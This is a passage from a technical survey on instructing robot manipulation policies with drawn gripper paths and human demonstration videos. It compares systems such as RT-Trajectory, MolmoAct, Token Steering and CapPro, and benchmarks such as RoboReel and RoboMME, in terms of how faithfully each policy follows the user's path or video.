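The pretesting worked because the policy responds to changes in the drawing. In one example, the robot had to put an apple on the top level of a stand. With the first sketch, it didn't lift the apple high enough. The second sketch's curve rose to a higher peak before coming down to the target, and the robot succeeded from the same starting scene. Gu and colleagues call this "prompt engineering", by analogy with rewording a request to a language model.

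They also tried the policy in four unfamiliar rooms in two other buildings. With some redrawing of the path, it could open a cabinet with a hinged door, although it had only learned to open sliding drawers. They present these runs as examples and don't give success rates.

Redrawing a curve is much less work than retraining a policy, but it changes what the drawing means. Suppose the robot tends to travel 5 cm below the curve. A user who wants the mug to travel 20 cm above the table learns to draw the curve at 25 cm. The sketch then describes a path the user doesn't want, and the run they do want lies outside the sketch's acceptance set. Given the same sketch, a policy that follows curves exactly would move the mug 5 cm too high.

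The redrawn sketch is therefore partly tuned to one policy and no longer records only the user's intent. If someone later used a collection of these sketches to study what people want from robots, or to train another policy, the data would include corrections for the first policy's errors, with no sign of which parts were corrections.

The user also has to watch the robot fail before they can correct it. This is harmless when the robot puts the apple on the wrong level, but with the glass of water, it may spill the water the first time it fails.

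### Four sources of sketches

Gu and colleagues made sketches for new tasks in four ways:

- **Drawings.** A person draws on the robot's current camera image with a mouse and clicks to mark where the gripper should close or open. They can also enter heights at chosen points, and the program interpolates between them.
- **Human videos.** Software tracks a person's hand in a first-person video. Two points on the thumb and two on the index finger stand in for the gripper, and a depth image supplies their 3D positions. The researchers marked by hand when the person grasped and released the object.
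- **Code.** The language model GPT-4 receives an instruction and the positions and sizes of the objects, and writes a program that produces a series of gripper poses. The system then draws these as a curve.
- **Image generation.** A model receives the instruction and the current image, and generates a picture of the curve.

The curves from videos were more irregular than those in the training data, while the curves from code were straighter. The table gives the success rates of the 2.5D policy.

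| Source | Pick up an object | Open a drawer | Fold a towel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human video | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Code | 89% | 60% | 25% |

The training data included both picking up objects and opening drawers, so only the towel-folding results are comparable with the main test, where hand-drawn sketches also led to 75% success. There were only four videos of towel folding. Gu and colleagues show examples for generated images but give no success rates.

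A drawing comes directly from the user, even if redrawing has altered it, whereas a video records the person's actual movement, including any wobbles and habits they would not have asked the robot to copy.

When a language model writes code to draw the path, it makes some of the choices. Gu and colleagues' website includes a program that GPT-4 wrote for the instruction "open the top drawer". In the comments, GPT-4 lists several feasible ways to grasp the handle and picks a grasp from the front "for simplicity". It also sets the length of the pull to 25 cm. The user specified neither the grasp nor the distance, and might have wanted the drawer open by only a hand's width to avoid hitting a chair.

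The comments also rule out a grasp from below because the robot would collide with the cabinet. When the system turns the program into a sketched curve, it drops this reason and the hand orientation that the program had calculated.

In HAMSTER, the route depends on the recordings the model learned from. Li and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models drew paths poorly, so they trained one on about 320,000 examples from simulation and 110,000 from real robots. They also simplified the training paths with an algorithm that removes points close to a straight line between other points, which removes a detour if it is small enough.

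Adding depth makes the drawing task harder. Hwang and colleagues tested whether models could place both the grasp and the release within 5 cm of the recorded positions. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in 16% of 148 test cases, and the model they trained succeeded in 42%.

A machine-drawn path combines the user's request with guesses about whatever the request left open, and the curve doesn't show which parts were guessed. The user could check and correct the path before the robot moves, which is not possible when a policy turns an instruction directly into actions. But the user can only correct guesses that are visible in the curve.

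Drawn paths can also help a robot learn a skill, instead of serving as an instruction each time. *Sketch-to-Skill*, by Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, uses them to start and guide reinforcement learning.

### What the curve leaves out

A trajectory sketch conveys the gripper's route and the places where it grasps and releases. It omits several other aspects of a task:

- **Hand orientation.** The curve follows the gripper's centre, so a level mug and a tilted one can have the same sketch.
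- **Force.** Li and colleagues acknowledge that 2D paths "cannot communicate nuances such as force or rotation". The green circle looks the same for an egg and a can.
- **Absolute speed.** The red channel encodes the fraction of the run that has passed. A run of 10 seconds and one of 40 seconds along the same route get the same colours if their relative timing is the same. The sketch can show that the robot should slow down near the tray, but not how fast it should go there.
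- **The final scene.** The blue circle shows where the gripper opens. It doesn't show which object the gripper was holding, whether the object should be upright, or where anything else should be.
- **The reason for a detour.** An operator may have swerved to avoid an object, or because their hand was unsteady. Hindsight labelling draws both swerves in the same way.

Because of the last omission, a person drawing a sketch can't mark one bend as essential and another as accidental. Gu and colleagues want the sketch to be coarse so that the policy can adapt it to what the camera shows. The policy therefore needs some freedom to depart from the curve, but the sketch doesn't indicate where it can do so safely.

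### The path round the glass

The route round the glass is easier to specify on one side than on the other. Suppose again that the camera looks down at 45°, and that the user wants the gripper to pass 25 cm behind the glass, as seen from the camera, at a height of 10 cm. In the image, the gripper appears at the same pixel as it would directly over the glass at a height of 35 cm. A 2D sketch of this route therefore also matches the route over the glass, which the user wants to forbid.

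If the gripper passes 25 cm in front of the glass, the line of sight reaches the table before it reaches the glass. None of the alternative positions along that line are above the glass, so even a 2D curve excludes the forbidden route. To send the mug behind the glass, the user has to specify heights.

Let γ be a curve with heights that passes in front of the glass, p the place marked for the grasp, and q the place marked for the release. Taken literally, the sketch has the acceptance set

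A(γ, p, q) = {τ : the gripper follows γ, grasps an object at p and releases it at q}

The table compares this set with the user's set U.

| Course of events | In the user's set U? | In the sketch's set? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mug follows the curve to the tray | yes | yes |
| The same, but the gripper brushes the paper aside | yes | yes |
| The mug goes round the back of the glass instead | yes | no |
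| The mug passes over the glass | no | no |
| The gripper follows the curve, but the forearm passes over the glass | no | yes |
| The gripper follows the curve, but a wide object in its grip knocks the glass | no | yes |

Unlike the goal image, the sketch allows the paper to move and rules out carrying the mug over the glass. But it restricts the route too much, and it constrains only the gripper's centre. If the mug is 8 cm wide, a curve that passes 5 cm from the glass leaves a gap of at most 1 cm, and the gripper's own width may fill that gap.

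The sketch also depends on the glass staying where it was when the user drew the curve. If someone later moves the glass onto the detour, the curve leads the gripper into it. The glass appears in the policy's camera images, but the sketch doesn't identify it as the reason for the bend.

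## Whether policies obey a drawn path or treat it as a hint

A curve that passes in front of the glass protects it only if the gripper stays close to the curve. A conventional motion program can follow a path almost exactly, but a learned policy may depart from it because the policy also relies on the camera image and patterns learned from its training data. Most experiments with drawn paths measure whether the robot completed the task, which is weak evidence of how closely it followed the path.

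### Exact execution against a learned policy

Gu and colleagues compared RT-Trajectory with a planner that executes the path exactly. The planner uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper in a given pose. It works from the 3D gripper poses behind the sketch, which include information the 2D sketch leaves out, such as height and hand orientation. It doesn't adjust the poses to what the camera shows. The table gives success rates.

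| Source of the path | Task | Exact planner | Policy, 2D | Policy, 2.5D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human video | Pick up an object | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Human video | Fold a towel | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Code from a language model | Pick up an object | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Code from a language model | Open a drawer | 71% | 60% | 60% |

The paths from video are shaky, and their positions depend on an estimate of where the person's fingers were. If the estimate is a few centimetres off, the planner closes the gripper beside the object, whereas the policy can see the object and correct the last part of the movement. The paths from code are straight and precise, because the language model wrote them for a planner of this kind, so the policy has less to correct. It still did slightly better at picking, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its ability to adapt to an object's orientation.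 Opening a drawer requires a firm hold on a small handle and a straight pull, so the policy's own imprecision probably outweighs the benefit of its corrections there.

A simple hypothetical model shows how the same looseness can help in one case and hurt in the other. Suppose that the planner goes to the grasp point on the path, while the policy goes halfway between that point and the point it would choose from the camera image alone. The path's error has a standard deviation of σ, the camera-based choice has one of 2 cm, and the two errors are independent. The policy's error then has a standard deviation of

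√(σ²/4 + 2²/4)

For a rough path with σ = 4 cm, the policy's error is about 2.2 cm, well below the planner's 4 cm. For a precise path with σ = 1 cm, it is about 1.1 cm, slightly above the planner's 1 cm. The policy is more accurate than the planner whenever σ is above about 1.2 cm.

The policy's advantage over the planner in picking from video is large enough to be convincing, although the trials are few. Gu and colleagues had 18 videos of picking. The policy's 94% fits 17 successes in 18 runs, but 42% isn't possible in 18 runs, so the planner must have had a different number. The drawer result is weaker evidence because Gu and colleagues don't report the number of trials, and 71% and 60% could come from as few as 5 successes in 7 runs and 3 in 5.

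Success also doesn't measure how closely a policy follows its path. The planner failed in more than half of the picking runs from video, presumably while following its path almost perfectly. In one of the drawer runs, the policy tried to pull the handle as the path indicated, failed, then left the path and opened the drawer by grasping its edge.

RT-Trajectory attempts to follow a sketch but does not guarantee that it will, and Gu and colleagues leave stricter enforcement near fragile objects to future work. In the mug example, the user would probably want the robot to follow the path exactly as it passes the glass, but more loosely near the mug's handle, where the robot can use its camera to improve the grasp.

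### Measuring the distance between two paths

Measuring obedience requires a distance between the drawn path and the path the gripper took. Comparing the two at equal times doesn't work well, because a robot that follows the curve perfectly after a short pause would be behind at every step. Two common measures avoid this by pairing every point on each path with at least one point on the other, never going backwards along either path.

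The discrete Fréchet distance looks for the pairing whose largest gap is as small as possible, and returns that gap. This is the version of the leash measure for paths stored as lists of points. If P and Q are the two paths, p₀ and q₀ their first points, and P′ and Q′ the paths without those points, then

F(P, Q) = max( d(p₀, q₀), min{ F(P′, Q′), F(P, Q′), F(P′, Q) } )

where d is the ordinary distance between two points. The three options in the minimum correspond to moving on along both paths or along only one of them. When one path is down to its last point, all the remaining points of the other pair with it.

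Dynamic time warping uses the same kind of pairing but adds up the gaps:

W(P, Q) = d(p₀, q₀) + min{ W(P′, Q′), W(P, Q′), W(P′, Q) }

Suppose that a drawn path runs straight for 40 cm and has five points, 10 cm apart. The table compares it with three runs.

| Run | Discrete Fréchet distance | Dynamic time warping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cm to one side of the path at all five points | 2 cm | 10 cm |
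| On the path at four points, 6 cm to the side at the middle one | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| On the path throughout, with a pause at the start | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The Fréchet distance ranks the steady offset as closer to the drawing, while dynamic time warping ranks the single swerve closer. If the glass stands 5 cm from the middle of the path, the swerve could hit it and the steady offset would not, so the Fréchet distance is the more useful measure here. But neither measure takes the glass into account, so a 6 cm swerve away from it gets the same score as a 6 cm swerve into it.

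The spacing of the drawn points also affects the discrete Fréchet distance. If they are 10 cm apart and a run that follows the line perfectly is recorded every centimetre, some recorded points lie 5 cm from the nearest drawn point, so the distance is 5 cm. Adding more points along the drawn line solves this.

Gu and colleagues used Fréchet distances to measure how new a movement was, not how well the policy obeyed the sketch. Their evidence for obedience is pictures of runs and the observation that the policy follows the desired paths closely. In two informative examples, the sketch conflicted with the most similar training data. In the first, the most similar training runs closed a drawer and stayed higher, but the policy followed the sketch down to a bottle. In the second, the robot had to push a chair. The most similar training runs closed the gripper at the first contact, but the sketch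 had no grasp mark there, and the policy kept the gripper open. The sketch can therefore override patterns learned in training, although two chosen examples don't show how often it does.

### Redirecting MolmoAct with a drawn line

*MolmoAct: Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. Given an instruction and a camera image, MolmoAct first outputs a coarse description of depth in the scene, then a planned gripper path of up to five points on the image, and then the actions. The user can instead draw a path, which the system overlays on the camera image. The model then outputs actions from that image and the instruction, skipping the depth and planning steps.

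The steering test used two bowls, one clean and one dirty. The robot first received an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and MolmoAct planned a path towards one of them. The user then tried to redirect the robot to the other bowl, either by sketching five points in a web interface or by changing the written instruction. Each method had 15 episodes. An episode scored 0.5 if the robot moved towards the intended bowl, 0.85 if it grasped the bowl, and 1 if it lifted the bowl.

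Drawing led to an average score of 75%, which is 33 percentage points more than written corrections. Lee and colleagues call this a success rate, but it includes partial credit. Their table of individual episodes shows what the robot achieved:

| Outcome | Drawn line | Written correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved towards the intended bowl | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Grasped it | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
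| Lifted it | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Average score | 75% | 41% |

The drawn line scored higher in eight episodes and the same in the other seven, so the advantage is consistent within this small test. But it partly reflects the model's training data. The demonstrations for this task had only two instructions, one for the clean bowl and one for the dirty bowl. The ten participants had to use different wording, such as "pick up the bowl that is pink" or "pick up the bowl further". The only two written corrections that led to a lift were "lift up the dirty bowl" and "pick up the bowl that is dirty", which both kept the word "dirty" from the original description. The drawn lines, however, had the same format as those in training. Training on more varied instructions might narrow the gap.

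The scoring doesn't measure deviation from the path. A robot would get full marks even if it ignored the shape of the line and took its usual route to the bowl where the line ends. The test therefore shows that users can choose a destination by drawing, but not that they can choose a route.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues report that the robot often follows the intended path within the image but makes unintended or imprecise movements towards or away from the camera. They suspect this happens because the drawn line contains no depth, and suggest using the model's own depth estimate to turn the line into a 3D path. The error is especially serious for a user who wants the mug to pass in front of the glass, because the mug can drift back towards the glass while appearing to stay on the line.

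Drift also affects how useful the model's own planned paths are. A user could inspect a path before the robot moves and stop the robot if the path crosses the glass. But the model can output actions that depart from its planned path, so a safe path does not guarantee a safe movement. Lee and colleagues had people compare planned paths from several models in more than 1,000 votes, and MolmoAct's did best. The votes did not measure whether a robot would follow the paths.

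### How training affects obedience

Hindsight labelling does little to train a policy to follow the path strictly, because the path always agrees with the recorded actions. If demonstrators always took the same route to a given object, the policy could learn to identify the object from the end of the line and reproduce the usual route. It would do well on the training data without learning to follow the line's shape. Its behaviour in new cases would then depend on which cues it had learned to use.

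Varied routes make that shortcut less useful. Half of the demonstrations for MolmoAct's bowl task took alternative paths to the same bowl, so the model could learn how different lines correspond to different movements. Lee and colleagues recommend such variety for steering in general. They also found that training paths gave better steering when a vision-language model chose the points directly than when a detector marked the gripper with a rectangle. The detector's points tend to cluster near the rectangle's centre and vary too little.

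HAMSTER trains its low-level policy on true paths calculated from the robot's recorded positions. At test time, the policy receives paths predicted by a model, and these can be wrong. Its training includes no wrong paths, so the policy isn't taught when to depart from them.

How the policy receives the path also affects task completion. Li and colleagues tested two formats on a real arm in pick-and-place trials. With the path drawn over the camera image, the robot completed 7 of 10 trials from the original camera position and 4 of 10 from a new one. With the path supplied as a separate image, it completed 10 of 10 and 9 of 10. The low-level policy here converts the scene into views from virtual cameras, and Li and colleagues think this conversion can break up a line drawn on the image. The policy apparently made better use of an intact line. Because the test again measured task completion,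 it doesn't show how close the gripper stayed to the line.

*AnyUser* describes a more direct approach, in which the distance from the drawn path is part of the training objective. The system cuts the user's sketch into segments at sharp turns or when a segment gets too long. For each segment, a network chooses one of seven commands: go forward, turn 45° or 90° to either side, check under an object, or cover an area. During training, a simple simulation traces the path that the chosen commands would produce. Dynamic time warping then compares this path with the sketch, and the total loss is

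L = L_task + 0.1 L_kp + 0.05 L_traj

L_task penalises wrong commands, L_kp penalises errors in locating the sketch's corners and ends, and L_traj is the dynamic time warping distance. The three terms have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each one matters, but L_traj does penalise a set of commands that leads away from the drawn line.

This term improves the commands on average during training but doesn't enforce the path when the robot runs. The commands are also coarse. If a stroke runs at 20° to the nearest available heading, a robot that follows that heading for a metre ends up 34 cm to the side of the stroke. Later turns can bring it back, and this precision may be good enough for vacuuming round a sofa, but not for carrying a mug past a glass. The user study's completion rates of 85.7% to 96.4% measure how often tasks were finished, not how often the robot followed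 the line.

### Token Steering and the strength of a user's input

Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, describe Token Steering, a method with an adjustable balance between user and policy. The user presses keys for left, right, forward, back, up or down instead of drawing a path. The method works on an existing VLA without further training.

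The VLA, π0-FAST, encodes each short stretch of movement as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered symbols from a fixed list. The first tokens encode the overall shape of the movement and later ones add finer detail. When the user presses a key, the program:

1. Converts the direction into a velocity for the gripper, and then into velocities for the joints.
2. Encodes that movement as tokens in the same format.
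3. Puts the first few of these tokens at the start of the robot's next action sequence.
4. Lets the policy generate the remaining tokens from the camera images, the instruction and the tokens already in place.

The inserted tokens are fixed, but the policy chooses the rest of the sequence, so the movement as a whole is still a compromise.

Chan and Kao tested inserted sequences of 8 to 36 tokens. Four blocks surrounded a bowl, and the instruction didn't specify which one to pick up. The program inserted tokens for a movement towards one of them. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled, averaged over successful trials.

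| Inserted tokens | Picked the intended block | Path efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

A single token had little effect, given that choosing at random among four blocks would succeed 25% of the time. Two tokens were enough to determine which block the robot chose. With more, the gripper tended to overshoot and took a less direct path, because the policy had less opportunity to refine the movement. When Chan and Kao inserted two tokens further along the sequence, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but it chose the intended one less often.

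In a study with seven users, keyboard steering raised the success rate for putting a banana in a drawer and closing it from 10% to 72.5%. Chan and Kao observed that the policy helpfully softened the users' input. Each key press stood for a fixed speed that would probably have slammed the drawer, but the policy closed it gently. The same softening would be unwelcome if a user pressed a key to pull a mug away from a glass and the robot moved only part of the way. The study measured task completion and had no condition in which avoiding damage required the full correction.

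### Conflicts between the drawing and other information

Whether a policy obeys a drawn path is easiest to see when the path conflicts with something else the policy could follow. In the MolmoAct test, the user's line conflicted with the path the model had planned, but the instruction fitted both bowls. Chan and Kao tested a similar conflict, in which the correction agreed with the instruction and opposed only the policy's mistake. Given either of two instructions, including "pick up the green cube and place it in the bowl", π0-FAST always picked the wrong block. When they inserted tokens that steered it towards the right block, it succeeded every time, with fewer than a quarter of the tokens in a run coming from the steering program.

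A harder test would pair a line drawn to the dirty bowl with an instruction to pick up the clean one. The result would show which input the policy follows. It wouldn't settle which input should take priority, because the user may have changed their mind after writing the instruction or may have drawn the line carelessly.

Conflicts with the scene are more common in practice. For example, someone may move the bowl after the user has drawn a path to it. A policy that leaves the path because the image shows the bowl elsewhere does what the user wants, as RT-Trajectory's policy did when it corrected inaccurate grasps. But a policy that relies on the image in the same way might also replace a long detour with a direct route over the glass, because the space there looks free. The user drew the detour to prevent that.

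An experimenter could test whether a policy follows a drawn route by drawing two paths with the same start and end that pass an obstacle on opposite sides. A policy that follows the line will change sides when the drawing does, while one that uses the line only to identify the destination will take much the same route both times. The experimenter could also record the discrete Fréchet distance between the robot's path and the drawing, and the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle. The bowl test needed only one more measurement of this kind to distinguish a chosen route from a chosen destination.

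### The chance of touching the glass

The following hypothetical example shows why a small average deviation may not be small enough. Suppose that the drawn path would leave 6 cm between the mug and the glass. As the mug passes the glass, its sideways error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 cm. The mug touches the glass if the error towards it exceeds 6 cm, which is 1.5 standard deviations:

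P(contact) = P(Z > 6/4) = P(Z > 1.5) ≈ 0.067

where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance of contact is about 7% per run. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one contact is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%.

The average size of the sideways error in this example is 3.2 cm, roughly half the clearance, so reporting that average would make the path look safe. The task success rate would also look good, because the mug reaches the tray in nearly every run and may do so even after touching the glass.

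If the policy has a small bias toward cutting corners and passes 2 cm closer to the glass than the drawn path, only 4 cm of clearance remains, and the chance of contact rises to about 16%. Without this bias, reducing the chance to one in a thousand would require the user to draw the path with about 12 cm of clearance or the policy's standard deviation to fall to about 1.9 cm.

An exact planner could reduce the sideways error to a few millimetres. But if someone moves a glass onto the path, protecting it requires an enforced keep-out zone that moves with the glass.

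## Demonstration videos

A user can also film someone doing the task. The video shows the route, as a drawn path does, but also how the hand holds and tilts the mug, how fast it moves, and how the table looks at the end. RT-Trajectory can reduce such a video to the hand's path, and Dex-One2Many reduces it to a series of relations between objects. Other systems keep more of the video, which raises the question of how much the robot should copy.

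### Words, vectors and hand positions

Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, introduce RoboReel, a benchmark of ten tabletop tasks such as closing a drawer, pushing a cube and stacking three cups. Six people recorded 2,000 videos for its main tests. Half of the videos show a table with only the objects for the task, and half include distractors. The researchers rebuilt the table, objects and camera views in a simulator. There, a motion planner produced robot runs for training, and the trained policies attempted the tasks. The benchmark compares three ways of using a video:

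- **Words.** A vision-language model watches the video and writes a plan or an instruction for another system to carry out. SeeDo does this with pick-and-place actions only. In a second version, the instruction goes to π0.5, a vision-language-action model.
- **Learned vectors.** A network encodes the video as lists of numbers that the policy takes as input. UniSkill uses one list of 64 numbers per clip. Vid2Robot compares 16 frames of the video with the robot's recent camera images. Gu and colleagues also adapted π0.5 to take 32 frames of video, each encoded as 16 vectors. Its written instruction is always "complete the task", so it has to work out the task from the video and the scene.
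- **Hand positions.** Software tracks points on the person's hand and on the objects in 3D. A policy called PointPolicy learns to predict where the hand points will go next, and the robot's gripper follows them. This requires carefully calibrated cameras.

One version of the video-conditioned π0.5 takes frames at even intervals. In the other, a vision-language model marks keyframes, such as the moment when the hand touches an object, and the program favours frames close to them.

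### Results on RoboReel

The table gives success rates without distractors. Each figure comes from 60 simulated trials, except possibly the SeeDo figures. The policies were not trained on the test videos.

| Task | SeeDo (words) | π0.5 (words) | π0.5 (even frames) | π0.5 (keyframes) | Vid2Robot | UniSkill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a drawer | – | 88.3% | 98.3% | 100% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
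| Push a cube | – | 18.3% | 78.3% | 100% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Press down a toaster | – | 31.7% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Take the lid off a pot | 54.1% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 71.3% | 1.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Pick up a cube | – | 6.7% | 55.0% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Put toys in a basket | 18.7% | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty a basket | 7.8% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 0% |
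| Put a toy in a drawer and close it | – | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack three cups | 0% | 0% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

The keyframe version closed the drawer and pushed the cube in every trial but stacked the cups in only 5 of 60. None of the systems got above 22% on the four multi-stage tasks, because the whole attempt fails if one stage does.

Gu and colleagues conclude that learned encodings consistently do better than words. This is true of the π0.5 versions, but Vid2Robot and UniSkill also use learned encodings, and they average 6% and 11% across the ten tasks, compared with 19% for π0.5 with words. SeeDo had the best result with the bowl, though its actions rely on exact object positions from the simulator. The base model seems to matter at least as much as the format, and Gu and colleagues attribute the strong results of the video-conditioned π0.5 to its earlier training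 on large amounts of robot data.

The two uses of π0.5 differ in training as well as format. Gu and colleagues trained the video versions for 50,000 steps and the word version for 30,000, with more of the word version's network frozen. The captions were also imperfect. In a published example, the vision-language model generated an instruction to put a panda-shaped object into the bottom drawer. The benchmark's toy panda task also requires closing the drawer, so the caption omitted part of the goal as well as how to achieve it.

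Better captions seem to narrow the gap. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 detailed captions they had checked by hand. π0.5 succeeded in 73% of simulated trials on familiar tasks, compared with 81% for the best policy that received the video.

Distractors made the RoboReel tasks harder. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

| Policy | No distractors | Distractors in training and testing | Distractors only in testing |
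| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 (words) | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| π0.5 (even frames) | 51% | 44% | 24% |
| π0.5 (keyframes) | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| Vid2Robot | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| UniSkill | 11% | 12% | 11% |

Choosing keyframes helped mainly when the distractors were new to the policy. Gu and colleagues think that evenly spaced frames include many uninformative ones, which distract the policy more in an unfamiliar scene. Even with keyframes, the success rate for pushing the cube fell from 100% to 32%.

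PointPolicy did well at pushing the cube and closing the drawer, and distractors hardly affected it. It did poorly at grasping, and it never succeeded at pressing the toaster or at any of the four tasks with several stages. The method recovers the gripper's position only to within 2 to 3 cm, which is enough to close a drawer but often not enough to grasp a small object. PointPolicy also learns each task separately from 100 human videos and receives no video when it runs, so the user cannot specify a new task by showing it one.

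To compare the simulator with reality, Gu and colleagues tested the keyframe version and UniSkill on a real arm in three tasks. Success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.94. For six pairs of results without ties, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent results. The agreement is encouraging, but six pairs is a small sample, and the correlation partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others for any policy.

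### Scoring by the final state

A video shows a complete course of action, yet RoboReel admits only tasks with a goal that a program can check in the simulator's state. The cube task counts as done when the cube has moved at least 5 cm in any horizontal direction. If x(s) is the cube's horizontal position in state s, the acceptance set of the test is

A = {τ : ‖x(s_T) − x(s_0)‖ ≥ 5 cm}

The video does not appear in this formula. If the person in the video pushes the cube gently to the left with one finger, a robot still succeeds if it shoves the cube to the right or picks it up and puts it down elsewhere. So the perfect score on this task doesn't show that the robot copied even the direction of the push. The drawer task is similar, since the drawer only has to close by half of its open range.

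Gu and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They chose such tasks because simulators handle soft objects poorly and because it is hard to check a task that has no testable goal. They let the six participants choose their own strategies, so the videos differ in how the tasks are done, but the scores ignore these differences. *RESET* (2026) describes a more recent system that derives its success test from the demonstration's final state alone.

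The training data also give a policy little reason to copy the manner. The program pairs videos with robot runs by task, not one to one, so a video of a push to the left can go with a robot run that pushes to the right. Let k be the task, V the video and τ the robot run. For a given task, V and τ are independent, so

p(τ | V) = Σ_k p(k | V) p(τ | k)

A policy that fits these data perfectly uses the video only to identify the task, so a number from 1 to 10 would work just as well. In some trials the scene alone may be enough, because a table with only a toaster on it suggests just one of the ten tasks. Running the policy with the wrong video, or with none, would show how much it relies on the video.

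### One video for an unfamiliar task

A task label is not enough for a task absent from training, so tests with unfamiliar tasks give better evidence that a policy uses the video. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe CapPro, another extension of π0.5. They trained it on 13 simulated tasks, then gave it an instruction and a single human video for each of 26 new ones, without further training.

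CapPro encodes eight frames of the video and combines them with the robot's current view to extract what is relevant at that moment. During training, it also predicts a caption for the current phase, such as "Move and rotate the fan". Each new task had 200 test runs, and the table gives average success rates.

| Policy | Small changes from training | New objects or interactions | Combined tasks | All 26 |
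| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | 34.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Instruction and plain video input | 25.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| CapPro | 44.8% | 29.0% | 20.7% | 29.5% |

The plain version adds the encoded video to the policy's other inputs, much as the video-conditioned π0.5 in RoboReel does, and it did worse than a policy with no video. Replacing the phase captions with one caption for the whole task lowered CapPro's average from 29.5% to 12.7%, although it improved results on the training tasks. The policy apparently had to learn which part of the video matters at each moment. On a real robot, CapPro folded trousers in 7 of 10 trials and sorted workpieces in 2 of 10, while the policy without video failed every time.

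*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches the robot's progress to the video more explicitly. At each step, the policy estimates how far it has got in the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and derives actions from that prediction. The policy learned from about 193,000 robot runs on 229 tasks and about 5,800 human videos.

Given one human video and a written instruction for each new task, a two-armed robot using HOST succeeded in an average of 62% of trials. The best of the other policies given the video succeeded in about 19%, and the best policy given only an instruction succeeded in about 17%. Another policy reached 56% after further training on 50 robot demonstrations per task, but collecting and training on those demonstrations took hours. Teaching a task with HOST took an average of 29 seconds, essentially the time needed to record the video.

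Matching the stages greatly improved HOST's success rate. A version given the whole video as input succeeded in 21% of trials. Selecting a section of the video by elapsed time raised this to 29%, and selecting it by progress in the task raised it to 45%. The rest of the improvement came from training the policy to predict its state at the next stage of the video instead of its state a fixed time ahead.

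Largely the same group had earlier built ViVLA, described in *See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on 892,911 pairs of demonstrations and robot runs, and made some of the pairs by reconstructing a human video in 3D and rendering a robot doing the task in the person's place. Such pairs can share a grasp or a route as well as a task, so a policy trained on them could learn to copy how the person did the task. Chen and colleagues report improvements of more than 38% on unfamiliar real-world tasks with human videos.

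These results show that a video can convey how to do an unfamiliar task. But people judged HOST's trials by whether the robot completed the task, and CapPro's success rates also measure completion. A robot that follows the stages in order can therefore get a full score even if its grasp and route differ from those in the video.

### Tests that vary the manner

Testing whether a robot copies how a task is done, as well as the result, requires videos that reach the same result in different ways. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on robot memory, includes four such tasks. In one, the robot watches a video of a cube being moved and has to move it by the same method, which can be picking it up, pushing it or hooking it with a stick. In another, it has to grasp a peg by the same end as in the video and insert it from the same direction. In the other two, it has to reproduce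 a path, either across targets or around sticks.

The policies are again versions of π0.5. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Information from the video | Same method | Same peg end and direction | Same path across targets | Same path around sticks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Steps written by a trained model | 82% | 4% | 13% | 8% |
| Correct steps supplied by the simulator | 87% | 10% | 95% | 55% |
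| Encoded frames | 78% | 8% | 54% | 67% |

Words did as well as frames on the cube task, where a short instruction can tell the robot whether to push or pick up the cube. For paths across targets, frames did much better than the steps the model wrote. The policy succeeded 95% of the time on these paths when the simulator supplied the correct steps, so words can describe them, and the main loss occurred when the model wrote down what had happened. Little can be learned about copying from the peg task, because the insertion itself was difficult and even correct steps led to only 10% success. On a real robot, the policy reproduced a drawn pattern in 8 of 10 trials with frames and 2 of 10 with written steps.

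A caption can also describe how the task is done if the designers ask for it. In *VABench* (2026), a model takes a video of a successful run and generates a summary that can cover where to grasp, how to approach and how to coordinate two arms.

The *RoboMME* tasks show that policies can reproduce a method or a path from a video. However, the videos show the robot itself, so the policy does not have to translate human hand movements into robot movements. Each task also sets in advance which feature counts, so the policy never has to infer whether the user cared about the path or just wanted the cube moved.

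For human videos, *The Imitator Game* comes closer, because people rate the quality of the imitation from 0 to 10 as well as whether the robot finished the task. The researchers vary how much the robot's scene differs from the video:

- With the same objects in the same places, the robot should reproduce the motion.
- With the objects rearranged, it should reach the same final state by another route.
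- With different objects of the same kind, it should do the same task.
- With a different kind of object, it should serve the same purpose. If the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag and the robot has only matcha powder, it should mix the powder.

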